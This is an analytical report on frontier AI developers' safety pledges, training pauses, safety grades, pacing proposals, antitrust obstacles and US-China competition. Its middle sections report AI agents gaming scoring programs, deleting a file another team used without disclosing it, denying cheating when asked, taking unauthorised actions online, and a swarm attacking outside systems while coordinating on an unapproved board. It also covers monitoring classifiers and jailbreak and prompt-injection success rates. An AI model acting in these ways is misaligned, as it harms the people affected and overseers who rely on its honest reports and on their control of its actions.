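In the same update, OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It would also announce the adjustment and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. One news report, *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025), attributed the change to growing commercial pressure to release models quickly.

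Fortune contrasted OpenAI's 2025 rules with its earlier promise to release nothing above "medium risk". The company would now consider releasing a "high risk" model with suitable precautions, and even a "critical risk" one if a rival had already released something similar. This comparison overstates the change because the labels had changed meaning. In 2023 "medium" described the danger that remained after OpenAI had added its safeguards, while in 2025 "High" described what a model could do without them. The same well-protected model could therefore be medium under the old rules and High under the new ones.

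The new framework was also stricter in some ways. OpenAI began to track AI self-improvement as a separate danger. It set a critical level, reached when models improve by a generation in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keep up that pace for several months. At that level, OpenAI would halt further development until it had worked out adequate safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, calls the new version clearer than the old one but objects that OpenAI does not specify how sure it must be that its safeguards work.

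The clause about rivals makes some sense for misuse, but OpenAI did not limit it to misuse. If one company sells an unprotected model that can help to build a weapon, criminals will use that model, and strict safeguards on a second one will mostly inconvenience honest customers. The same reasoning does not apply to systems that escape their developers' control, because each careless developer adds a separate danger. Two systems that each have an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster together have an almost 10% chance of causing at least one.

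A company applying the clause asks how much risk it would add to what already exists. Glover's bandits could each have passed that test, because each took only one bean from every plate. OpenAI has to stay only somewhat safer than the offending rival, so the least careful company at the frontier can end up setting the standard for every company that adopts such a clause. Anthropic had put a similar exception in its policy in October 2024, six months before OpenAI did, so exceptions may also spread by imitation.

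### Anthropic's promise to pause

Like OpenAI's framework, Anthropic's original policy could require the company to stop development. PC Gamer quotes the old policy, which required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, also describe it as a commitment to pause unless the required safeguards were in place.

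Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, published in February 2026, dropped the requirement to pause. About five weeks later, Anthropic clarified that it would "remain free to take measures such as pausing" whenever it thought them appropriate. The decision to pause was therefore up to the company, as it would have been without a policy.

Anthropic explained the change in its announcement by three problems:

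- Its tests could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, so crossing one did not persuade governments or rivals to act.
- American politics had turned against regulation and towards competitiveness.
- One company could not meet the strictest requirements alone. The research institute RAND had concluded that nobody could yet protect a model against the most capable state hackers, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies.

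Competition between companies does not appear on this list, but Firstpost quotes a statement to Business Insider in which Anthropic also cited "heightened competition".

One threshold concerned AI that doubles the rate of AI progress. METR later studied nearly the same question at Anthropic, but its estimate was too uncertain to show whether the company had reached the threshold.

Even with the third problem, competition is still part of the explanation. If a developer had no rivals and could not yet secure a dangerous model, it could wait until someone learned how. Under its old policy, Anthropic might have had to pause for a long time while its rivals carried on, because nobody could meet the security requirement.

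Anthropic had also loosened the policy before. In May 2025 it narrowed one of the policy's security standards, which no longer required the company to protect models against sophisticated insiders, such as employees with the skill to steal them. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under that standard. Anthropic called the revision minor. The timing suggests that the company changed the standard to one it could meet by the release date, though an attainable standard may still be much better than none.

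Version 3.0 replaced the duty to pause with more disclosure. Anthropic now publishes a list of safety goals, and it grades its progress on them but does not promise to meet them. It also publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. In some circumstances, outside experts must review a version of that report with few or no redactions. Since April 2026, the trust that helps choose Anthropic's board has had the power to approve those reviewers. Some of the goals were modest. One was to launch ambitious research projects on information security, which Anthropic marked complete within six weeks.

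In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic has basically given up on hard commitments and will now release a model whenever it finds its own arguments reasonable. He still prefers an open retreat to silently breaking the promises later.

The change matters less if rivals never believed the old promise, because a commitment that rivals ignore does much less to make a race safer. Anthropic had always kept the right to revise its policy, so the promise gave OpenAI and Google little reason to slow down. Employees, customers and safety researchers who had taken the promise as binding lost more from the change.

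### Which promises gave way

The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or cancelled pledges to pause unilaterally as they approached certain red lines, which the reviewers called "moving goalposts". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) argued that the companies' voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had built a lasting replacement.

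The same four companies once banned military uses of their models but gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. DeepMind's founders had made such a ban a condition of selling the company to Google. The reviewers criticised Anthropic's military work as well, although the company still sets limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

Promises that burden companies less have lasted better. Since May 2025 Anthropic has run filters that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, which it reports it could do at a reasonable cost to the business. Some other companies have added similar filters. Anthropic kept its filters when it dropped its duty to pause, and the companies kept publishing policies and test results. Race models predict this pattern, because a practice with a small safety tax does little to weaken a company's position in the race, while a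 company that pauses alone may lose its place.

The pattern also shows that a company's written policy is an imperfect guide to its conduct. OpenAI reportedly shortened its tests before it rewrote its framework, so its practice changed while its written rules stayed the same. Anthropic changed its rules on pausing, but as far as outsiders can tell, it would not have paused under the old rules either.

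By September 2026 the heads of these companies were calling for a slowdown that they had each declined to promise on their own. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thinks they see themselves in a prisoner's dilemma, where neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without assurance that the other will not take advantage. He adds that both were preparing to sell shares at valuations above a trillion dollars, and that AI stocks fell after the calls for restraint.

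A company that would slow down if it were assured that its rivals would too is in a coordination game, where inspections might be enough to sustain a pact. The companies' statements support that description, but such statements are easy to make, and the falling share prices show that investors may have different incentives from the executives.

In June 2026, Amodei set out Anthropic's proposal for rules that would bind all developers. Independent testers would have to check the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed. A company can campaign for such a law without giving up any of its lead, so the campaign is weaker evidence than a pause would be that the company is willing to make sacrifices for safety. Gan's model would also predict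 such a campaign from a company that cares about safety, because a lab loses far less by delaying when its rivals have to wait too.

### Grades for nine companies

The *AI Safety Index* is meant to give companies an incentive to prioritize safety by embarrassing those that neglect it. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a voluntary company survey. The table shows the overall grades from the two latest editions and the July 2026 grades in two areas. "Existential safety" covers how companies are preparing for AI that could escape human control.

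| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | C− | F |
| Z.ai | D | D− | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | D− | F |
| xAI | D | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F | F |

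Four of the eight companies graded both times did worse in July, one did better and three stayed the same. The grades show no sign of a race to the top over those months, though small shifts may reflect changes in the panel or its indicators. Signing the Seoul commitments made no consistent difference either. Mistral, which signed them, and DeepSeek, which did not, both failed on safety frameworks.

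The grades partly reward openness. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, in which Anthropic got its best mark, a B+, and a company that keeps good safety work secret will get little credit for it. Poor grades may at least embarrass companies into disclosing more. When the previous edition came out, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reported that five leading companies had taken part in the institute's survey for the first time. The institute campaigns for restraint in AI development, and the experts on its panel volunteered, so they may be stricter than a random group of specialists. This affects the overall level of the grades more than the ranking. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the scores are not a measure of how safely any particular model behaves in use.

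### How often the models cheat

Finding out how models behave requires testing them. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of such tests. One test measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for instance by tampering with the program that scores them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to free up storage space. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

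Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios, repeating each variant five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. Two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, cheated in 4.1%. The rate was 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had the seven lowest rates. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), freely downloadable models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst.

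Small differences mean little, because the plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. But models from the same company differ widely, and the company's founding purpose cannot explain those differences. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, about an eighth of the rate for Gemini 3.8 Flash. It also cheated less often than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which did so in 14.1% of runs.

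The ranking depends on the test. Google's newest models were among the strongest at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or message that an agent reads. But in tests of safeguards against biological misuse, a single attempt succeeded 2.9% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% with Gemini 4 Neon. If repeated attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 50% chance of succeeding within about 24 tries with the OpenAI model and 11 with Google's. Gray Swan found that safeguards weaken under sustained pressure, so the number of tries needed may be lower.

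Gray Swan has a conflict of interest. Its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on OpenAI's board and chairs its safety and security committee. The OpenAI Foundation confirmed he still held that post in September 2026. Gray Swan also sells private tests to AI developers. It pays for the public tests itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy and releases the results in full. But it keeps the test questions secret so that developers cannot train on them, which means outsiders cannot check whether the questions favour anyone.

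### Whether companies founded on safety do better

The founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were worried about AI, and these companies hold the top three places in the *AI Safety Index*. Two of the three also have the lowest cheating rates. This is some evidence that the founders' concern had a lasting effect.

xAI is the awkward case. Elon Musk, who had warned about AI for years, founded it in 2023 after saying that he would rather pause AI development but thought a pause unrealistic. His company failed the Index and came second to last in Gray Swan's test of cheating. The founders' stated fears were much the same at all four companies, so the difference must lie in what they did afterwards.

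Doing better than rivals is also a low standard. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, July 2026) reported that all five frontier models tested by the AI Security Institute had cheated on hacking tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker) reported another British evaluation the next month, in which agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models took unauthorised actions online. The swarm of about 1,200 agents that attacked outside computer systems that summer also came from OpenAI. Those agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board. GPT-6.2 Astra is a later model and may have improved, but Gray Swan's ordinary tasks are also a gentler test than a hacking contest.

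The low cheating rates also have a commercial explanation. OpenAI and Anthropic sell agents to businesses, and a business that finds its agent deleting files or faking results will look for another supplier. A company that cared only about revenue would try to stop its agents from cheating, and competition would push its rivals to do the same. Customers have much less reason to reward a company for withholding its best model.

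## Delayed training, withheld models and what they cost

Companies have withheld their best models even though customers may not reward them for it. They have also postponed training, which is a bigger sacrifice in a race because it can delay later models too. The table lists the main cases since 2019.

| What the company held back | Length | Stated reason | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: the full version of GPT-2 | February to November 2019 | Fake news and spam | Little, since OpenAI had no product |
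| Anthropic: the first Claude | Spring 2022 to March 2023 | Avoiding a faster race | OpenAI launched its chatbot first |
| Anthropic: Claude Mythos Preview, except for chosen users | From April 2026 | Its skill at hacking | Sales to everyone else |
| OpenAI: some training of its newest models | Two weeks in August 2026, longer for the largest run | Safeguards had to catch up | Later releases slipped |
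| OpenAI: training and testing of its most capable models | 6 to 11 days in September 2026 | Agents got around security limits | "Real", according to OpenAI, but no figure |
| Anthropic: the first stage of training its next model | November 2026 to January 2027 at the earliest | Better security and alignment | At least six weeks of its lead |

### Models kept from the public

GPT-2 could write passages that readers mistook for a person's work. OpenAI feared that people would use the model for fake news and spam, so in February 2019 it released only the smallest of four versions. That version had 124 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, and the full version, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. By then it had found no strong evidence of misuse.

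In August 2019, two graduate students at Brown University published their own copy of the full model that OpenAI was withholding. They had trained it with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. The delay had therefore kept others from having the model for about six months. Some researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get attention, and critics made the same accusation when it paused training in 2026.

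Anthropic probably gave up more by using the first Claude for safety research instead of releasing it. ChatGPT came out before Claude and had an estimated 100 million users within two months. Nobody can tell how many of them would have chosen Claude if it had come first. The decision also didn't prevent a chatbot race, since OpenAI reportedly rushed to release ChatGPT after hearing about Anthropic's plans.

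In April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected companies and to people who maintain widely used software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a model that could exploit them. Anthropic lost sales to everybody else but could still use the model itself. According to a summary by Fudan University, the company reported that Mythos Preview, while still unreleased, achieved a 52-fold speedup on a code optimisation test. A developer that withholds such a model may even extend its lead by using it for research while its rivals cannot.

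### How the 2026 slowdown began

In the summer of 2026, AI agents from several companies attacked computer systems or took other unauthorised actions online during safety tests. In July, 1,134 employees of AI companies signed a letter about the pace of development.

On 7 August, OpenAI said that an unreleased model called Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI又宣布“暂缓前沿模型训练”？* (2026), from the Chinese financial news service 财联社, explains that a model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a broad goal. OpenAI suspended all work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

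Eleven days later, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores it gets. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published by OpenAI, attributes the slowdown to the attack by OpenAI's own agents on the AI company Hugging Face and to the early evidence about Astra. According to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026), Altman wrote that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime".

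Some of the training had restarted by the time of the announcement, but the largest run was still on hold. 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, reports that Altman still expected to release new models soon but thought the pause would delay later ones.

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. Anthropic had already backed a coordinated slowdown among leading companies in an earlier report, but Amodei now set out a plan in three steps:

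1. Each frontier company lets embedded evaluators check whether it keeps its safety promises. They would examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products, and report any incidents. Amodei compares them to bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's own staff.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
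3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Altman, Musk and Hassabis backed Amodei's call the same day. Their support showed that the leading companies could agree in public, but it did not oblige any of them to slow down.

OpenAI halted training again later that month. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that it did so hours after disclosing on 25 September that its agents had exceeded their instructions while searching government websites. OpenAI said it would resume only when confident in its additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again in future.

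Accounts of this halt differ. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) says that it lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, so it would have begun several days before the announcement. If it began on 25 September, it lasted only about six days. OpenAI confirmed on 23 October that training had resumed. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* adds that the company had also restarted internal use of its most advanced systems.

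### The White House accord

According to Condon, President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" to slow AI, days after he agreed with Xi Jinping to share information about its dangers.

On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* names Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia as participants in the meeting. The companies promised internal controls, internal and external audits, and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) and *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala) both stress that the accord is voluntary, although Open Magazine reports that the White House was considering giving it legal force.

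Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei was more positive because the accord recommended industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluators. Both descriptions are fair, since outside audits could make a later agreement on pace easier to verify, but the accord contains no such agreement.

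### The proposals of 30 November

In his second essay, Amodei proposed five elements for an American law:

- assessments of each new frontier model's risks
- mandatory testing by the government or licensed outsiders
- embedded evaluators
- a speed limit on AI that improves AI
- a power to block models whose abilities have outrun their safeguards

Recursive self-improvement comes in degrees, and the speed limit has to account for that. Companies have long used AI for routine tasks, such as writing code that filters training data. At the other extreme, a model might design its successor without any person understanding how. Amodei proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the abilities of later ones. Regulators would not have to decide which research tasks are dangerous, but they would still have to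 decide which models are "significantly" more capable.

Anthropic voluntarily adopted a shorter version. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that the company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on better models. Anthropic called this an experiment.

Anthropic also delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks. Pre-training is the first stage, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text and other data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the explanation that Anthropic wanted better alignment and better protection for the model's weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy the model. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, so it was a precaution, unlike OpenAI's two halts.

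Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal a few hours later. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue that keeping people in control is a reason both to continue building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to humans. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), developers would agree on a series of capability thresholds and would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each one. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew.

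OpenAI suggested perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, as the common measure. A score of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely continuations, so a lower score is better. Perplexity takes little compute to calculate and is easy to repeat, provided everyone uses the same text and counts its units in the same way.

Perplexity is a poor guide to some of the abilities that caused concern in 2026. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking or managing other agents without making it better at predicting text. Perplexity is also hard to relate to human ability, since even fairly small language models predict text better than people do. OpenAI says the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which is closer to the real worry but much harder to express as a number.

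Constantin notes that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

### Whether anything slowed

From the outside, AI development did not appear to slow in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI released Astra as GPT-6 Astra and followed it in November with GPT-6.2 Astra. On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 to the public and offered Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model, to approved organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research. Google's Gemini 4 models were also available by early December.

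On 20 November METR reported that the length of software tasks models can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, task length would have grown by about 80% since OpenAI announced its training pause in August. The earlier Anthropic report that Fudan University summarised put the doubling time at about four months, so these estimates give no sign of a slowdown.

This does not prove that the pauses failed. The trend covers many months, and even if a two-week halt stopped all progress, it would reduce the length of task models can complete on any given date by only about 8%. Also, the models METR can test have usually finished most of their training. If Altman was right that the August pause would affect later releases, its effect should show up in 2027.

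Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, used his group's model of AI progress to estimate and compare the effects of what Anthropic had done and what it had proposed. The table gives his median estimates, which are highly uncertain.

| Measure | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that automates nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
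| 60–90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The estimate for the longer wait generously assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every model improvement, however small. The delay grows over time because slower research produces the next model later, and that model must then wait too.

Lifland estimates, using a model, that the six-week delay to pre-training would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. During the six weeks, Anthropic's staff can keep improving their training methods and existing models, so the delayed run can start from a better position. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both can be right, since a company may lose six weeks of sales from a new model while the field slows by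 only a few days.

The figure of two or three days is also a poor measure of how much the delay improves safety. Anthropic said it wanted the time for alignment and security. If that work makes the next model much harder to steal, the delay was useful even if capabilities arrived on the same day as they would have without it.

Outsiders have had to take the companies' word for most of this. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pre-training one set of models and would now use the time and computing power for later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a fake pause. 刘 reports similar doubts about OpenAI in August. Some people online wondered whether companies would start to blame safety for training runs that had gone badly, since nobody outside could tell the difference.

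Embedded evaluators could help settle such questions, and Amodei says they have begun work at Anthropic. They could check whether a training run had a start date before it was delayed, and what the company did with the computers reserved for it. If the computers went straight to another project that improved capabilities, the company gave up less than the delay suggests.

### What holding back cost

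OpenAI says its September halt came "at a real competitive cost" but has not published an estimate. It also has a reason to stress the cost, because it wants shared rules so that cautious companies do not fall behind.

OpenAI slowed some of its training in August, when it was already behind Anthropic on revenue and its investors wanted it to catch up. 刘 reports that investors were disappointed when OpenAI's quarterly revenue rose by 18% to $6.7 billion in the three months to June, while its operating loss grew to $12.3 billion. Anthropic took in more than $11.5 billion in the same quarter. These figures predate the pause, so they don't measure what it cost.

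The safeguards also require extra computing power while models run. 财联社 describes classifiers that examine every fragment of text a monitored model generates and pass anything suspicious to an automated investigator, which should raise an alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing power the monitored models use, though the figure varies widely between tasks. This is one of the few published measurements of a safety tax. It applies only to monitored work, so the increase in OpenAI's total computing is proportionally smaller.

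Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year by the end of July, according to 刘. If its next model would raise this by a tenth (an invented figure), releasing it six weeks late would cost roughly $750 million in revenue. The loss would be much larger if customers moved to a rival in the meantime and stayed there, and smaller if Anthropic could shorten a later stage of training.

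So far there is little sign that rivals have gained from either company's restraint. After two halts, OpenAI still had the models that beat the British government's hardest hacking test, and Lotz places Anthropic at the forefront of AI development. One reader of StanislavKrym's post thought safety problems had slowed OpenAI by about as much as the delay slowed Anthropic, which would leave their relative positions roughly unchanged. But Anthropic's delay had barely begun by early December, and any ground it loses would show only when the next generation of models comes out.

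These cases count against the claim that rivals will immediately crush a company that slows down. They provide much less evidence about a pause of six months or a year, which no leading company has tried. The 14-day wait is also only about a sixth to a quarter of the period Amodei wants the law to require, which is the kind of gap Gan's model predicts.

The same reader defended Anthropic's position. He wrote that stopping alone is a bad bet if the company thinks AI has an 80% chance of going well in its hands and a 60% chance in someone else's, even though a 20% chance of disaster is a strong reason to want everyone to slow down. The argument depends on those two estimates, and the company has an obvious interest in believing it is the safer developer.

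### Whether pacing serves the leaders

David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that rules end up serving the companies they are supposed to restrain. The accusation is easy to extend to pacing, because slowing everyone down may keep the leading companies in front, and a company with billions in revenue can afford audits and evaluators more easily than a start-up can.

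Whether pacing protects the leaders depends on how governments write the rules. A ban on training any model above a fixed size would stop newcomers from catching up. A waiting period only for models that advance the frontier would delay the leaders and let other developers continue. Amodei's proposal is closer to the waiting period, but testing and audit requirements for all large developers would tend to protect the leaders.

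Other parts of his proposal are hard to explain as self-interest. He wants a federal law to set a minimum standard that states could exceed, and he says complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz, who often criticises Anthropic, strongly agrees with him on both points. A company that mainly wanted friendly rules would more likely ask for a single national standard and immunity for anyone who met it. Still, Anthropic could sincerely want safety rules and also benefit from them, so legislators should judge each rule by its effects on newcomers as well as on risk.

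Dave Karpf, who studies media and politics at George Washington University, objects that AI companies should not set the pace. A company that can choose to slow down can also choose to speed up again, and the public has no vote on either decision. In *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Landymore (2026) makes a related point by mocking Altman for worrying about the speed of a technology his own company is building.

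Amodei and Altman accept part of this. Amodei wants a government agency to have the power to block a model, and OpenAI says that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. But the companies wrote both proposals and decided when their own pauses would end. Lifland expects disputes over which models the government should block, because the science of judging AI risk is still poor. He still thinks giving the government this power would be better than trusting companies to weigh the public's interests against their own.

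Lifland would also prefer to cap the computing power that companies can use for AI research, rather than block models when their abilities outrun their safeguards. Inspectors could probably measure computing power more easily than they could judge whether a model was safe, but a simple cap would treat careful and careless research alike.

Until governments act, companies will in practice set the pace of AI development, either deliberately or through competition. Karpf's objection is a good reason to distrust voluntary pauses as a permanent system, but it does not mean that a company worried about its next model should train it anyway.

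### Antitrust law

American antitrust law is an obstacle for companies that want to slow down together. It forbids agreements that unreasonably restrict competition, and courts are especially hostile when rivals agree to limit output. An agreement between two AI companies to delay releasing their next models by six months could look like two manufacturers agreeing to keep goods off the market. Amodei acknowledges that some of the most useful forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" without government support.

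A safety motive may not be a sufficient defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of professional engineers that had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price. The society argued that competition would lead to cheap, dangerous buildings. The court held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so the engineers could not defend their rule by arguing that competition itself was harmful. An AI company that argued that racing makes AI dangerous would be making a similar argument.

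Encouragement from officials does not guarantee antitrust immunity either. In a 1940 case about oil companies that had propped up petrol prices, the Supreme Court held that the companies would not have been immune even if government employees had known of the scheme and tacitly approved it. The White House accord avoids the problem mainly because it does not limit how much the AI companies build or how fast.

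The obstacle depends on how developers coordinate. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose that developers test their models for dangerous abilities and pause certain work when a model fails. Other developers would hear about the failure and pause related work too, and all of them would resume only after adding adequate safeguards. Alaga and Schuett consider four versions: each company decides for itself under public pressure, the companies make an agreement, they all rely on the same auditor, or, in the strictest version, the law requires them to pause.

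An agreement between companies carries the greatest antitrust risk. A company that pauses by itself, as OpenAI and Anthropic did, has made no agreement with its rivals. Rivals may also generally lobby together for a law that would slow them all down, and obeying it would not be a conspiracy. Joint work on safety tests usually carries less risk than a joint limit on output, because courts weigh the benefits of that work against any harm to competition.

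The US government could also remove much of the risk. The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defence and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. Congress could pass a narrower exemption for AI safety. Either would require an administration willing to help companies slow down, and President Trump said in September that he was not.

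## The contest between the United States and China

In September 2026 President Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails to AI because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The national objection to careful development rests on three premises: the first country to build the most advanced AI will gain a lasting advantage, China is close behind, and China will not slow down. If all three are true, American caution would give China the advantage. Chinese developers would take the risks that American developers avoided, and if nothing went wrong, China would have the stronger weapons.

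### Who makes the objection

In February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. That July, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which describes a race for global dominance in AI that the United States has to win. The plan also supports safety work that does not hold American companies back, including research on controlling AI systems and tests of frontier models for national security risks.

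David Sacks helped write that plan as Trump's AI adviser and has since left the government. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that Sacks was among those who responded to Amodei's September essay by warning that a slowdown would let less scrupulous adversaries catch up. Sacks also dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. By his reasoning, a voluntary slowdown would also help China, so the dare makes most sense if he expected the companies to refuse.

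Amodei accepts much of the objection. He and Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, called AI probably the most strategic technology in history and asked for strong export controls in *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage*, published in The Wall Street Journal in January 2025. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes Amodei's more recent warning that Chinese projects with a lead could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

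### Whether a lead would last

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, disputes the first premise in *Most Technologies Aren't Races*. He compares AI to the stealth bomber, which gave the United States a modest edge that a rival could remove by stealing the technology.

Alexander made an exception for a fast takeoff, in which AI improves itself so quickly that a country with a six-month lead could develop fusion power and starships overnight. He thought this unlikely because computing power often limits progress, and he doubted that the winner could control such a system.

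He also suggests, less convincingly, that if an aligned AI brought unlimited wealth, even Xi Jinping would have little reason to put anyone in a camp, because nobody could threaten his rule. This is a guess about how unopposed rulers behave, and there is little historical reason to rely on it.

Recursive self-improvement can make a lead more valuable even without an overnight takeoff. According to METR, the length of software task that the best models can complete doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025. At that rate, a country nine months ahead would have models that could complete tasks about 2.4 times as long as its rival's could. At the latest rate, a doubling every 3.6 months, they could complete tasks 5.7 times as long, so the rival would be at a bigger disadvantage even though it was still only nine months behind.

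The rival will still reach the leader's present level nine months later. The advantage would last only if the leader used those months to do something the rival could not undo, such as disabling its nuclear weapons or data centres. Models that break into simulated company networks may be a step towards that, but they are a long way from finding and disabling submarines armed with nuclear missiles. So Alexander's comparison understates what a lead is worth now, and a "lasting advantage" would require an ability that nobody has demonstrated.

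### How far behind China is

The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Anthropic, which wants stricter controls on China, also says that Chinese developers' models are not far behind in intelligence.

The gap in computing power is much wider, though its size depends on what people count:

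- The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* reports an analysis that Anthropic cites, in which Huawei's chips provide only 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. That is a ratio of 25 to 1, rising to 50 to 1, but it compares two chip suppliers. Chinese companies also use Nvidia chips.
- Epoch AI estimated in May 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the world's large AI clusters and China 15%, a ratio of 5 to 1. Its data covered only a fraction of all clusters.
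- Bauschard cites estimates that the United States has more than ten times as many data centres as China. They count buildings of very different sizes.

China's seven-month lag is shorter than its much smaller supply of computing power might suggest. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* attributes part of this to efficiency, because Chinese companies lack chips and capital and have had to find cheaper methods. Anthropic also points to smuggled chips, data centres rented abroad, and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It says Chinese developers have used thousands of fake accounts to collect such outputs. Anthropic competes with these companies, which may bias its account, but that account would explain how their models stay close behind with a fraction of the hardware.

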